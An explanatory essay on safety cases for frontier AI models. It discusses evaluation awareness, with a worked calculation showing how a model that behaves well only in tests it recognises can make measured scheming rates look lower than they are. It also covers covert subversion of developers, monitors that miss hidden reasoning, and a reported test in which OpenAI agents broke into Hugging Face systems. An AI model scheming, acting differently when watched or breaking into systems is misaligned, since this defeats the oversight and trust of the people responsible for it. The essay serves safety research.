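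Redwood Research writes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that if the training discouraged a model from writing about goals such as gaining power, people may have missed evidence that the model acts against its developers' intentions (misalignment). Later models that learn partly from this model's outputs could have the same problem. A constant score is some reassurance, but it could stay constant even if a model omits only rare, serious statements that the score's tests don't provoke.

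In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to get worse as the loss falls further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November 2026, states that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A safety argument based on a model's written reasoning therefore needs a new measurement for each model, because the previous model's score is likely to be too optimistic.

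### When the model recognises a test

A wet road doesn't behave differently because engineers are recording it. A language model may, because a test prompt can contain signs that it is a test, such as an unlikely story or a conveniently placed temptation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters for a safety case if the model behaves better in tests that it recognises:

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × (rate in unrecognised tests) + a × (rate in recognised tests)

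where a is the share of tests that the model recognises.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that deliberative alignment had greatly reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Feakins and colleagues report that scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%, and treat this as an example of reducing a risk.

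Evaluation awareness makes such a figure hard to interpret. Suppose a model schemes in 10% of tests before training and never recognises that it is being tested. After training, it still schemes in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but it recognises 91% of them and behaves well in those. The measured rate falls to 0.9%, although behaviour in use hasn't improved. The reported reduction may be genuine, but the two percentages can't establish this without evidence of how often the model recognised the tests.

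Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. If a model passes all of 30,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. But if it recognised 99% of them as tests, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit for that behaviour is about 1%. The share it recognised is also unknown, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

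Developers can make tests more realistic or replay requests from real use. OpenAI acknowledges that rewarding aligned behaviour can work very well in the average case, but wants future models to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. A good average test result can't by itself show that a model would keep those values when it believes it is unsupervised.

### What kinds of safety case have people proposed?

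For the most capable general models, called frontier models, most proposals concern catastrophes. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** measures around the model would prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave well.
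- **Deference:** for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

Inability is the easiest of these to test, since a model that can't carry out the early steps of a cyberattack probably can't carry out the whole attack. But testers have to show that the failure wasn't due to a badly worded prompt or a missing tool. The inability argument also no longer holds once the model gains the ability, and Pachocki reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity at losses below 0.8.

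*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) sketches how developers could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Evaluation awareness is most damaging to this kind of safety case, because a scheming model has a reason to do well on the tests meant to detect scheming.

### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that these proposals begin too late. Under them, developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests and the like are only part of the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues want a language model's safety case to cover its whole life too, starting with decisions about data and architecture made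 before training.

They also find the hazards poorly defined. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model with a badly specified goal might do much less harm, and it is unclear when this becomes a hazard that the safety case must cover. If the possible harm is extinction, the usual method of multiplying probability by severity is not useful, because the severity seems infinite. Under a different rule, from British regulation, developers must reduce risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

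Their own example covers two hazards, deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument lists measures during development, at deployment and afterwards. Large-scale training data will contain some dangerous knowledge, so the developers first train the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risks must then do so in writing, including the risk that human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

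This is a better process than a round of tests before release, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Engineers can often calculate how much a thicker engine part reduces stress, but developers who add a training stage usually have to test the model to find out whether it worked, and the model may recognise those tests too. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer. *A Structured Approach* also concludes that the classical logic isn't enough on its own, and proposes updating the safety case whenever tests reveal a new ability or the model changes.

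### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI proposed moving part of the safety case to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

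Two of the guidelines reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* protect the evidence. The first is that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The second is that automated graders shouldn't see the written reasoning. Other guidelines reduce faults at the source, for instance by cleaning the training data and penalising models that exploit flaws in a task.

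This answers part of the objection that safety cases begin too late. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, and Feakins and colleagues had already criticised plans to write a separate case for each stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, connects the stages better. It describes safety cases as one of OpenAI's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release.

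OpenAI has also proposed common limits for all developers, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers wouldn't go beyond the first limit until they could monitor models well enough. This would be easier to check than a promise to be careful, if companies can agree on a shared test text and a way to correct for differences in tokenization. But the limit doesn't come from an analysis of hazards, unlike an ASIL. The similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also show how much more capable a model can become without crossing a log-perplexity limit, so the other measurements would have to account for that gain.

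Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to complement its safety cases, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. Goodfire will study the models' internals. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months on four claims about subversion, which means working covertly against the developers' intentions:

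1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests don't provoke it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because an absence of known attempts is weak evidence if monitors would have missed them. The second claim is weak if models recognise the tests. The first could provide more independent support, since assessors can inspect the training tasks and rewards directly. However, a model may learn something that no individual reward was meant to teach.

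Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a finding based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the assessors may report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.
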